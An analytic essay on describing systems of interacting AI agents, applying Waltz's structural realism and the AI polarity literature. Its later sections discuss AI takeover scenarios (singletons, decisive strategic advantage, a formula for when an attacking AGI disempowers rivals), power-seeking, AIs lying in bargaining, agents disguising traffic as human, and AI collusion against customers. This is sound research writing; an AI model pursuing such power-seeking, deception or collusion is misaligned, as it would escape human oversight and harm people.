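# Describing systems of interacting AI agents by their capabilities or by their goals and dispositions

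## What has to be described in a system of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks by taking actions over several steps, with some independence from human direction. Companies now run agents that browse shops, write and execute software, and answer customers' email. These agents have begun to interact, for example when one posts a price and another reads it and buys. A set of AI agents whose actions affect one another forms an ecosystem, and different parties often build and run its members. Assessing an ecosystem's risks requires a description of it. The simplest description records only how capable each agent is relative to the others. Fuller descriptions add what the agents are trying to achieve, how they tend to behave, and which agents interact with each other.

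Scholars of international politics have argued over the same choice for decades. Kenneth Waltz explained the behaviour of states largely by how capabilities are distributed among them. His critics replied that the same distribution can lead to peace or war, depending on what the states want.

### One market, two versions

Suppose four AI agents, A, B, C and D, trade in the same online market. A holds 40 per cent of the usable capability there, B 30, C 20 and D 10. "Usable capability" means everything that helps an agent get results in that market: the skill of the underlying model, computing power, money, accounts and permissions. The example rests on the large, undefended assumption that such different things can be measured on one scale.

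In the first version, the compatible market, the agents' goals do not conflict. Each agent sells a different product for a different client, and no client earns more when another agent fails. If A failed, the other three would lose a useful trading partner.

The second version, the hostile market, has the same shares, but all four agents now sell the same product. If A collapsed, its customers would move to the other three, so B, C and D would each gain by ruining A.

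Any measure that depends only on the shares is the same for both markets, including the effective number of units (one divided by the sum of the squared shares, here about 3.3). The list of possible winning coalitions is also the same if capability adds up when agents pool it. B cannot match A alone, but B and C together have 50 per cent against A's 40, B and D together equal A, and C and D together fall short. The same is true in the compatible market, where no agent has any reason to form a coalition against A.

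Although the three smaller agents would gain from A's ruin, they would need a way to find each other and agree on a plan before they could attack A together. They might also consider what would happen afterwards. If A's capability vanished with it, B would hold half of what was left (30 parts in 60), C a third and D a sixth, so C and D would face a leader with 50 per cent of the total instead of 40. Whether that would stop them depends on facts not yet included in the example.

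Writers in this debate use "structure" to mean the features of a whole system that explain how its members behave. On one view, the two markets share a structure and different agents happen to occupy it. On the other, their structures differ, because the reward for ruining the leader is as much a feature of the hostile market as the leader's 40 per cent, and does more to explain what happens next. People on both sides can agree on every fact about A, B, C and D, so the question to settle is which of those facts belong in the description of the system.

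### The terms

Definitions of "agent" vary widely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The earliest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Later ones require planning and action over an extended period. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a test they could apply to products on sale. Among other things, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and cope with vague instructions. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30, including ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser on a hosted virtual computer.

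A small ecosystem might consist of an online shop's customer-service agent, which runs on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and two visiting agents, ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's browser agent Comet. The agents come from three different companies, and each agent's actions change what the others encounter. Some writers use "ecosystem" more narrowly. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) reserves the word for communities of agents that may have distributed or competing goals, and contrasts them with small teams that share one objective. In the wider sense, these teams are ecosystems too.

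Capability is what an agent can bring about if it tries, including through its resources and access. The Breeze agents of the software company HubSpot work mainly inside a customer's own databases and tools, which limits their effect on the outside world however good the underlying model is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the same idea in their efficacy grade, which runs from 0 to 5 and combines an agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in. An agent with limited control over physical objects scores 3, as does an agent with much more control in a setting where humans have to carry out its suggestions. The same model may therefore make a strong agent in one ecosystem and a weak one in another.

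A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour aims at. For example, a user who tells Comet to order the cheapest available printer gives it a goal. The word does not imply feelings or desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have anything like human mental states, and Staufer and colleagues use verbs such as "pursue" as shorthand for computational processes. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), no software agent at the time of writing set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. Even if this is right, an assessor still has to examine which outcome an agent's behaviour serves, because it can differ from the goal that someone assigned.

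"Goal complexity", another of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, grades how difficult a goal an agent can handle, from a single direct aim up to generating its own goals without limit. They treat it as part of capability, I think correctly, though the name can mislead readers into thinking it describes which goals the agent has.

Two agents with the same grade for goal complexity may have conflicting goals, such as winning the same customers, or compatible ones. The grade doesn't distinguish between these cases.

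A value is a standard that carries over from one goal to the next and ranks or rules out ways of reaching them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code gets a new goal with every request, but if it values honesty, it should be honest about which tests failed on all of them. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task objectives from human values and from the preferences of particular users. It illustrates the distinction with an invented case in which agents acting for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm must deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. The agents share that objective, but the charity wants aid to follow need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants to keep costs down. Most real ecosystems are probably more like this case than like either version of the four-agent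 market.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation. Many websites use a file, robots.txt, to ask automated visitors to stay out of some pages. Staufer and colleagues found that agents acting for a user often ignore it, and Perplexity defends the practice by arguing that such an agent works like a human assistant. Obeying the file takes hardly any skill, so agents that obey it and agents that ignore it differ in disposition, though other cases are harder to classify. Unlike a log of past actions, a disposition also covers situations that have not come up yet.

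The pattern of interaction is who meets whom, what they can observe and say, and which rules and conventions bind them. Of the 30 agents in the catalogue, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and six support a protocol for messages between agents. ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a site can check where they come from. Six other agents present their traffic as human, so whoever deals with them may not know they are agents.

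### One agent and the whole population

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) profiles any agent, from a chatbot to a police officer, by its mission, its means, the constraints and norms of its environment, and the internal conditions it needs to keep working. Such profiles of A, B, C and D would show a lot about each agent, but they might not show that three of the four gain from the ruin of the fourth, because that only becomes clear when someone compares the profiles.

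Shares of capability work the same way. A's 40 per cent share depends on the capabilities of the other agents as well as on how fast A can fill an order. If B doubled its capability, A's share would drop to about 31 per cent without any change in A. Among 30 real agents, Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all depend on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. An inspector could examine any one of those products thoroughly without learning that a fault in one model family might affect many of the others at once.

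Testing agents separately for safety misses failures that can come from their interaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades among these. It advises firms that deploy several agents to test them together, even when each has already passed on its own.

The units in these systems are AI agents, not the states and companies racing to build AI, although the vocabulary comes from the study of states. Companies and agents do not match one to one. OpenAI alone has several products in the catalogue, and HubSpot's agents run only on OpenAI's models. Companies and governments are included as principals, the term *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses for the actors on whose behalf agents act. Principals often supply the goals, so two agents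 that serve their principals faithfully can still conflict if the principals' interests diverge. The number of agents is also more open to dispute than the number of states, because software is easy to copy.

### What the choice settles in advance

An assessor chooses how to describe a system before collecting any data, and that choice determines what gets measured. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) sorts what agents can do into cognitive, interaction and operational capabilities, with entries such as planning and delegating subtasks. An assessor who filled in that list for the hostile market would learn what B can do, but not that B is rewarded for ruining A. Staufer and colleagues cover more, with 45 fields per agent in six categories, including technical capabilities, autonomy, ecosystem interaction and safety. None of the six is devoted to goals, and the closest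 they come is recording the use that each product's makers advertise. This is understandable, since users set most goals after the product ships.

Another reason capabilities are easier to describe is that more developers report them. Nine of the 30 agents have published results on capability benchmarks, while the developers of 25 disclose no internal safety results.

The description also determines which systems count as alike. Suppose the compatible market ran for a year without trouble. If systems are described only by their capabilities, that year is evidence about the hostile market, because the two are the same kind of system. Once the description includes goals, the year provides little evidence about the hostile market. But the more an assessor includes in the description, the fewer past cases resemble the present one. With enough detail, every ecosystem is unique and nobody can learn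 from precedent.

European law uses capabilities to decide which AI models fall under its systemic-risk rules, then requires a broader description of those models. *AI Act Documents*, by the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, explains that the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model qualifies once its training passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider of a qualifying model must also examine its propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and its affordances, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Capabilities may well be enough for choosing which models to examine but not for assessing them.

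The description also affects which remedies people consider. Someone who sees only the figures 40, 30, 20 and 10 will think of capping A or strengthening D. If they also know the agents' goals, they may look for a way to stop A's customers from going to whichever agent brings A down.

### The candidate descriptions

The first candidate description records only capabilities. For the four-agent market, it consists of four numbers, so the two versions count as the same system. If this description predicts well enough, an assessor can skip the difficult work of finding out an AI agent's goals.

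The second records capabilities and goals, so it separates the compatible market from the hostile one. It usually includes dispositions too, since they also concern what an agent does with its capability, although two agents with the same goal may differ in how readily they cooperate or retaliate. Hammond and colleagues need goals to define the failures they study. They call a failure to work together miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. They call it collusion when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

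The third adds the pattern of interaction. In the hostile market, with the same shares and goals as before, B, C and D can plan a joint attack on A if they can exchange private messages. They will find that much harder if each sees only public prices. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that they regard as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives, including unequal information and the effects of network connections.

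They also ran an experiment in which the agents had the same goal and still failed. Two versions of GPT-3.5 each had to choose a driving action that would clear the way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had trained one on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which they described as pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention works among drivers who share it. Because the researchers created the mismatch deliberately and used models that are now old, the result is little guide to how often such failures happen in practice, but it does show that they can happen without differing goals.

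The third description takes the most work of the three because it has to cover the interactions between every pair of agents. Four agents make six pairs, and the 30 agents in the catalogue make 435, not counting copies.

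## Waltz's definition of structure

The idea of describing a system by capabilities alone comes from Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wanted to explain why states with very different governments keep behaving in similar ways. He argued that they occupy similar positions in a system, so he needed a definition of the system that did not depend on which states occupied those positions.

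The definition has three parts. The first is the ordering principle, which is how authority is arranged among the units. In a hierarchy, some units have the right to command others. Anarchy means that no unit has this right and there is no authority above them, though it can be peaceful. The second part is the differentiation of functions, which is how work is divided among the units, as it is among a country's courts, legislature and army. The third is the distribution of capabilities, which is how strong the units are relative to one another.

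Waltz first applies the definition to domestic politics. A British prime minister stays in office only with the support of a party in Parliament, whereas an American president has a separate mandate and may face a Congress controlled by the other party. Waltz argues that each arrangement produces a style of leadership that persists as office-holders change. British leaders, for instance, tend to move only as fast as their party will follow.

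### What varies among states

The ordering principle among sovereign states has been anarchy for centuries, because no government stands above them. States also perform much the same functions. Denmark and the United States both make laws, collect taxes, run courts and keep an army, but they differ in how much each can do. Waltz thinks anarchy causes this similarity. A state that gave up its army to specialise in farming would depend on its neighbours for protection, and nobody could force them to provide it. States therefore keep every essential function, so Waltz leaves functional differentiation out of his definition of international structure.

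That leaves the distribution of capabilities as the only part that changes from one period to the next. Waltz estimates it by ranking states on population, territory, resources, economic and military strength, and political stability and competence, all taken together. He needs only a rough ranking because he is interested in the number of great powers, which was two in 1979.

Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, says that scholars still largely take this three-part scheme for granted, although he thinks it describes political structures poorly. One difficulty is that, in Waltz's own book, the great powers manage international affairs in ways that small states do not, which looks like a difference of function. The political scientist John Ruggie raises a historical difficulty in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a 1983 essay on Waltz's book. Medieval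 Europe had no common ruler either, but kings, bishops, lords and cities held overlapping rights over the same land and people. If Ruggie is right, units under anarchy need not be alike, and Waltz dropped functional differentiation too early.

### The case for leaving goals out

Waltz's definition excludes what states want, how they govern themselves, and whether they are friends or enemies. It even excludes alliances, because he counts them as things states do within a structure.

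His main complaint about theories that start from such facts is that they are reductionist, meaning they explain the whole by the attributes and interactions of its parts. One of his targets is Lenin's account of imperialism as a product of capitalism. Waltz replies that empires are far older than capitalism, so capitalism cannot explain them in general. He finds the same fault in many theories presented as being about systems. As Ruggie reads him, a system must be more than the sum of its units' traits and must act as "a constraining and disposing force on the interacting units within it".

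Waltz's evidence is that states behave in similar ways across very different periods and governments. He thinks Thucydides' history of a war between Greek cities in the fifth century BC still makes sense to readers who live among nuclear powers. If monarchies, democracies and communist states all arm against strong neighbours, the cause probably isn't any one form of government. This inference is reasonable, but it rules out only traits that differ between the states. States with opposite ideologies may still share a goal, such as staying independent, and that goal could explain their similar behaviour. Behaviour also looks more similar when one describes it more coarsely. For example, the claim that wars recur is true of almost any period, but it doesn't help predict which two states will fight.

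Waltz also draws an analogy with economics. A competitive market arises unplanned from firms that each pursue their own profit, and it then limits what each of them can do. Without knowing anything about the owners' characters, an economist can predict that a lone seller will charge more than one of a hundred sellers would. Waltz wanted to use the number of states in the same way.

Economists still assume that firms seek profit, and Waltz likewise assumes that states seek to survive, because a state that disappears can achieve nothing else. He calls this assumption a simplification and allows that a state might prefer to merge with another. He does, however, exclude differences between states' goals.

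The four-agent market shows another problem with the analogy. Economists count sellers only after deciding which products compete. They would treat the hostile market as one market with four sellers, and the compatible market, with its four different products, as four markets with one seller each. In the second case they might never calculate the agents' shares. The count therefore depends on knowing who competes with whom. Waltz can take that for granted among great powers, since any of them might attack any other, but an assessor of AI agents has to find it out.

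His remaining reason is parsimony. A theory that included every trait of every state would describe the world without explaining it, and Waltz was content to explain a few important things. He did not claim to explain the foreign policy of any particular state, just as a theory of markets does not predict what Ford will do next year. This is a serious limit for someone who must decide whether agent A is safe to connect to a payment system.

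### Capability and its distribution

Waltz includes capability in his definition of structure but excludes ideology and aggressiveness, even though all three are attributes of states. He argues that although capability belongs to the individual state, the distribution of capability is a property of the system. That much is correct, since nobody could find a state's share by examining that state alone.

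But the same reasoning applies to goals. In the hostile market, three of the four agents gain from another's ruin, while in the compatible market none does. These proportions are properties of the whole market, just as the shares are. Alexander Wendt, one of Waltz's best-known critics, later included the distribution of interests in his definition of structure for similar reasons.

Waltz could answer that power exists only by comparison, while a state could be greedy on its own. That may be true of greed, but conflict between goals also depends on how units compare. B's aim of selling printers conflicts with A's aims only if A sells printers too. The distinction between a unit's attribute and the distribution of that attribute across units therefore explains how capability can belong in a description of structure, but not why capability alone should be included. To justify that, Waltz has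 to rely on recurrence and parsimony.

### How structure affects behaviour

Waltz names two ways in which a structure shapes what units do, the first of which is competition. Some states do better than others, through skill or luck, and the rest copy them or fall behind. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other armies imitated its general staff. This process doesn't require every government to be rational, or even to understand what is happening.

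The other way structure affects behaviour is socialisation, the pressure on members of a group to behave as the group does. Waltz's example is the Bolsheviks. Trotsky, their first commissar for foreign affairs, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the commissariat. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending a conference at Genoa with the capitalist powers and signing a conventional treaty with Germany.

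Waltz derives his best-known prediction, that states balance against power, from anarchy and the wish to survive. States can balance internally, by building up their own strength, or externally, by forming alliances. When they are free to choose, weaker states tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. He contrasts this with a contest for the leadership of a political party, where rivals rush to support whoever seems about to win, because the losers survive and can hope for a job.

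Waltz predicts that a new balance of power will form when the old one breaks, but not that any particular balance will last. The prediction is hard to test because it has no date, so a great deal of contrary evidence can accumulate without refuting it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no alliance of major powers formed against the United States, and some scholars concluded that self-help and power balancing belonged to the past. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz rejected that conclusion and maintained that a balance would return, though his theory could not predict when.

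He also argued that two great powers are safer than several. With two, each knows whom to watch, and neither depends much on allies. Five great powers make ten pairs, and each government has to guess who will side with whom. It may support an ally too readily or leave a threat for others to deal with. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary partly because it needed to keep its main ally. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would take on the burden of stopping Germany. Two powers are more likely to overreact to each other, but Waltz considered this less dangerous than miscalculation.

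The historical support for this is thin. Waltz had only one modern case of a two-power world, and both powers had nuclear weapons, which may have kept the peace regardless of the number of powers. He also defined stability narrowly, calling a system stable if it remains anarchic and the number of principal powers doesn't change much. By that definition, the two-power world ended in 1991, without a war between the two powers.

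### How much power is enough

John Mearsheimer starts from a similar picture, but argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that the safest position for a state is to be the strongest, because it can never be sure what others intend, now or later. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes a split between satisficers, who struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure, and maximisers, who continue until they dominate. Waltz belongs with the satisficers, usually called defensive realists, and Mearsheimer leads the maximisers, or offensive realists.

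Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, calls the theory a major advance but finds its pessimism not fully justified, partly because Mearsheimer neglects institutions and domestic politics. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that Mearsheimer treats national survival as an absolute goal without saying so. Because resources are scarce, a government that spends more on security has less for everything else, and at some point more safety may not be worth what the government gives up for it.

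This dispute matters for the choice of description because both theorists can start from the same anarchy and distribution of capabilities and still disagree about whether the strongest state will stop expanding. Mearsheimer's prediction of expansion depends on how much a state will give up for a little more security, and no list of capabilities includes that. This is true even if, as he would say, he derives the expansion from uncertainty and does not assume any lust for power.

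### Authority over AI agents

Unlike states, AI agents seldom operate under anarchy. Each agent in the four-agent market has an operator who can switch it off. Whoever runs the marketplace can close accounts or reverse payments, and the companies behind the agents can sue one another.

Waltz's practical test for telling the two conditions apart is whether a unit under attack can call on some agency for protection or has to protect itself. For AI agents the answer depends on where they meet. If A floods B with fake orders inside the marketplace, B's operator can complain to the platform. On the open web there may be nobody to complain to, or help may arrive days after an attack that took seconds. A robots.txt file cannot compel an agent to stay out, and a site cannot easily report an agent whose traffic looks human.

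Waltz considered treating anarchy and hierarchy as the ends of a scale but kept them as two distinct types because he thought that explained more. Using only two types leaves out little when the units are states. Most AI agents fall somewhere in between, so forcing them into one type would hide much of what an assessor needs to know. Ruggie's medieval Europe seems a closer parallel than the modern world of states, because an agent may answer to its user, its developer, a platform and more than one government, and their instructions can conflict.

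### Specialised agents

Functional differentiation matters again when the units are AI agents, because products such as Claude Code and Comet do different jobs. Suppose that D, with 10 per cent of the capability in the hostile market, is also the only agent able to process payments. A, B and C then depend on D, and ruining it would stop everyone's sales. One could count D's position as a capability and raise its share, but nobody could tell from that share alone that the other three cannot trade without D.

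Waltz could fairly reply that this fits his reasoning. Units specialise where some authority makes it safe to depend on others, and AI agents work under contracts and laws. His argument also implies that developers will build more functions into their own agents wherever outside services become unreliable or hostile, which an assessor could check.

The agents are also less specialised than they look. Many share the same few underlying models, and a general-purpose model can change jobs when someone gives it different tools and permissions. An operator might turn a shopping agent into a coding agent in an afternoon, whereas a state needs years to build an army.

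### Units that can be copied and retrained

Waltz relied on states being durable. He asked whether the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda were more likely to still exist in a hundred years than companies such as Ford, IBM, Shell and Unilever, and he bet on the states. The Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later, and all four companies outlasted it. His general point still stands, because states rarely disappear and new ones take a long time to form.

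Software agents can be copied, which makes it unclear how many units to count. Suppose A's operator starts a second copy of A with equal resources, and B, C and D don't change. If the two copies count as one unit, A's share rises from 40 to 57 per cent and the effective number of units falls from 3.3 to 2.5. If they count as two, each has about 29 per cent and the effective number rises to 4.3. The market therefore looks more or less concentrated depending on how the copies are counted, a choice Waltz hardly ever had to make.

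Retraining causes a different problem because it can make an agent more aggressive or more cautious without changing its capability much. States also change leaders, but Waltz expected competition to push them back towards familiar behaviour. If a developer can alter thousands of agents in one update, they may do damage before any similar pressure takes effect.

Waltz's assumption that states seek to survive is the one least likely to hold for AI agents. A state facing conquest normally resists, but a shopping agent may simply stop when its user closes the window, and its operator may replace it with a better one the next day. The company that runs the agent presumably wants to stay in business, but this does not give the agent itself a goal of survival. Perhaps capable agents with almost any goal would try to keep running, since they could achieve little once switched off. An assessor would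 need evidence of this before applying Waltz's theory to them.

### Which parts survive

The distinction between a unit's capability and its share of the total also applies to AI agents, because it is arithmetic and holds for any units that one can count and compare. The competition mechanism probably applies too, since users abandon agents that do badly and developers copy those that do well. However, this selection may reward behaviour that pleases customers more than behaviour that protects an agent from its rivals.

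B, C and D would have a reason to join together to balance against A, even in the compatible market, if A could destroy them, no one would stop it, and they (or their operators) cared about continuing to exist. Waltz would not require A to show hostile intent, because a strong unit may turn hostile later. That reason mostly disappears if the marketplace reliably protects its members. In the hostile market, the three might still attack A to take its customers, but Waltz's theory wouldn't explain this, since they would be acting for gain rather than safety.

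Waltz's claim that two powers are safer than several carries over least well to AI agents. Some of its logic might apply, since two agents have only each other to watch. But Waltz was concerned with stability among the great powers themselves, and an assessor of AI agents also has to think about people outside the system. Waltz saw an advantage in small numbers, arguing that a few great powers can manage their common affairs more easily than many. Similarly, two AI agents that dominate printer sales may find it easier than ten to keep prices high without ever fighting, which would harm their customers.

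## Describing AI systems by how capability is spread

Like Waltz, writers on advanced AI start by counting the most powerful units. They ask whether one AI system will end up far stronger than everything else, or whether several will stay close enough in strength to hold each other back. Polarity is the number of units powerful enough to shape the whole system, so the first outcome is unipolar and the second multipolar. Most of these writers have in mind systems that are far more capable than A, B, C and D and might control the world's future, not just a market in printers.

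### One dominant AI or many

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A world government would qualify, as would an AI that nobody could overrule. An AI could become a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. In the paper's multipolar scenario, something external, such as an international treaty, halts the agents' progress before any of them gains such an advantage.

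The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses different names for the two outcomes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). Monotheism is the world of the singleton, and polytheism is a long period with many AIs of roughly equal power. Polytheism ranges from an "AI-oligopoly", where a few systems compete and game theory can model each one's moves, to a "fully diluted" world with so many systems that economics and evolutionary theory fit better.

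Millidge argues that to become a singleton, a new AI would need a lead over its rivals and a way to widen that lead before they caught up. The way usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better successor. This would work only if the AI's capability doubled in much less time than the lead lasted. Millidge estimates that training a successor model takes three to six months, so a developer six months ahead would complete one or two rounds before its closest rival began. He also suspects that returns diminish, because each further gain in training takes a larger increase in resources, though he calls this evidence circumstantial. An AI that could learn new skills without retraining might improve much faster.

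The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Winning elections or cornering a market takes years, but a cyberattack on rival developers might take far less time. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier at that moment.

Even an AI that keeps growing faster than all its rivals may not win. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as Civilization. Against the computer, a player who pulls ahead usually builds on the lead and wins, but human opponents anticipate this and form a coalition. An AI that could beat any one rival might still lose to several at once, and he expects the result to be a fairly stable oligopoly.

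This applies Waltz's idea of balancing to AIs instead of states. Millidge acknowledges that it assumes agents maximise their relative power, as players in these games mostly do because they play to win. He notes that historical empires cared about other things too, and that AIs might agree to share resources in proportion to their strength. His forecast of opposing coalitions therefore depends on what the AIs want as well as how strong they are.

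### Attack time, defence time and lag time

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express the question about leads as a formula. The paper seems to have remained a draft, because the Center for AI Safety, whose philosophy fellowship produced it, lists it without a journal but marks another paper by the same pair as published.

The simplest version has two AIs, an attacker and a defender. The defender starts later, after a delay called the lag time. Each AI first goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The attacker then needs time to plan and carry out an attack (the attack time), and the defender needs time to protect itself (the defence time). A completed attack permanently disempowers any rival without a defence, and a completed defence always works.

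Counting from the start of the attacker's takeoff, the attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The defence is ready after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. Takeoff lasts equally long for both, so it cancels out, and the attacker prevails when

attack time < lag time + defence time.

For example, if an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 15 and the defender starts 20 days after the attacker, the attacker finishes five days earlier, even though attacking takes longer than defending.

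Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, an AI needs nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence three months before its rival gets to the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula doesn't account for this acceleration, because it treats an attack as either in time or too late, however much stronger the attacker is. They suggest that a later version could make the probability of success depend on the two sides' relative strength.

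The model accounts for intelligence, computing power and other resources only by converting them into time. If A's share is 40 per cent and B's is 30, B could be two weeks or two years behind, depending on how fast capability grows, so an assessor who knew only the shares could not apply the formula.

Nobody knows the three times for future AIs, so the draft offers two ways of working with guesses. The first uses only the order of the times, from shortest to longest. If either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time, the attacker must win, which happens in four of the six possible orderings. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might give those four orderings probabilities of 70, 20, 1 and 1 per cent, making the chance of a unipolar outcome at least 92 per cent. In the other two orderings, attack takes longest, and the result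 depends on whether the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time.

The second method assigns a mean and a standard deviation to each time. The standard deviation measures how widely the possible values spread around the mean. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume normal distributions (bell curves) and work out two cases.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the attacker prevails |
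|---|---|---|---|
| mean 60, SD 3 | mean 6, SD 1 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 1 |
| mean 15, SD 3 | mean 30, SD 3 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 0.003 |

To get the second result, take the attacker's margin, which is lag time plus defence time minus attack time. The attacker prevails if the margin is above zero. If the three times are independent, the calculation runs as follows:

- The mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12.
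- The variance is 3² + 1² + 3² = 19, since variances add even when one quantity is subtracted.
- The standard deviation is √19, or about 4.36.
- Zero is therefore 12 / 4.36, or about 2.75, standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that point with a probability of about 0.003.

In the first case the mean margin is 57 and the standard deviation about 3.3, so the attacker is practically certain to win.

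The second result is very small mainly because the assumed uncertainty is small. If the standard deviations of the lag and attack times were 10 days instead of 3, with the same means, the attacker's chance would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 20 per cent. With the original standard deviations, shortening the mean attack time from 30 days to 20 would raise it to about 32 per cent. A standard deviation of three days seems optimistic for events that have never happened. The two cases illustrate the method but are not useful as forecasts.

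Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag or the defence time will often exceed the attack time. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software. The defence works only if both find the same flaw, which is unlikely. With more investment, the defender may find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage can shift to the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers compete and to grow if capability advances in sudden jumps.

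### Power-seeking by definition

Every AI in the model seeks power by definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) normally means AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "AGI" only for general AIs that are strategic and power-seeking. Their simple model also requires the first AGI to attack, so the formula gives the outcome of a fight that the model assumes.

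The model assumes that agents seek power, so it provides no evidence that real systems would. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that they would, which depends on certain assumptions. The argument is often based on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. If that thesis is right, assuming power-seeking in the model may do little harm.

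Later versions in the draft let the AIs choose. The attacker compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from leaving the defender alone, and attacks if

(chance of success × value of winning) + (chance of failure × value of losing) > value of not attacking.

Suppose the chance of success is 92 per cent, and the attacker values winning at 100 and losing at 0. Attacking is then worth 92. The attacker strikes if leaving the defender alone is worth only 60 because the defender would obstruct its plans, but not if leaving it alone is worth 95 because the defender is a trading partner. The two AIs' capabilities are the same in both cases, as are attack, defence and lag times.

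Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth much more than peace, as long as the attacker believes the defender will obstruct it. That condition holds in the hostile market but not in the compatible one.

Adding more AIs also makes an attack less attractive. An attacker that wants to be the only survivor has to defeat every rival. If it had a 92 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of defeating all five. It would also have to divide its resources among them, which would lengthen each attack. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, because a stronger rival may already be preparing to attack.

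War would harm both sides, so two AIs might both do better by agreeing on how to divide resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that this would work, because each side could lie about its strength and the leader could break the agreement later. They make an exception for AIs designed with basic drives to tell the truth and keep bargains. These dispositions could determine how many AIs survive. The draft suggests that changing AIs' beliefs and values may be a more promising way to affect polarity than changing attack, defence or lag times directly.

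### Whether many AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that a multipolar outcome would be safer for humanity. Their main argument is a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values fit humanity's. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of living under an aligned one. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth will be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly have some advocates. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

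The argument relies on the law of large numbers, so it requires the AGIs' values to vary independently. If each of ten AGIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But if all ten come from the same training method, and that method has a 90 per cent chance of containing a flaw that misaligns everything it produces, then either all ten are aligned or none is. The chance that at least one is aligned is then only 10 per cent, even though the number of AGIs and their capabilities are the same in both cases.

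Actual populations probably fall somewhere in between. Nearly all of the 30 commercial agents in the catalogue discussed earlier depend on three model families. These agents are not AGIs, but they show how much the assumption of independence matters. If each of the 30 had an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one was. If all the agents in a model family shared the same outcome, leaving only three independent chances, that figure would fall to 27 per cent.

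One aligned AGI may also be too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a critical mass. If humanity needed at least three of ten independent AGIs to be aligned, the chance would be only about 7 per cent. That is worse than the 10 per cent chance with one AGI, or with ten that share a single flaw. If humanity needed 20 out of 100, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent. In a large independent population, roughly a tenth will almost certainly be aligned, but a fifth is very unlikely. Independence therefore helps only if a small minority of aligned AGIs can protect humanity.

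Millidge thinks that a population of AIs could keep a misaligned member in check, which he compares to how human societies restrain criminals, if defence is at least as easy as attack and enough of the other AIs are aligned. This offers little reassurance in the thought experiment, where nine in ten AGIs are misaligned. The outcome would then depend partly on whether the nine shared a goal and could act as a bloc, or had conflicting goals and spent much of their effort opposing each other.

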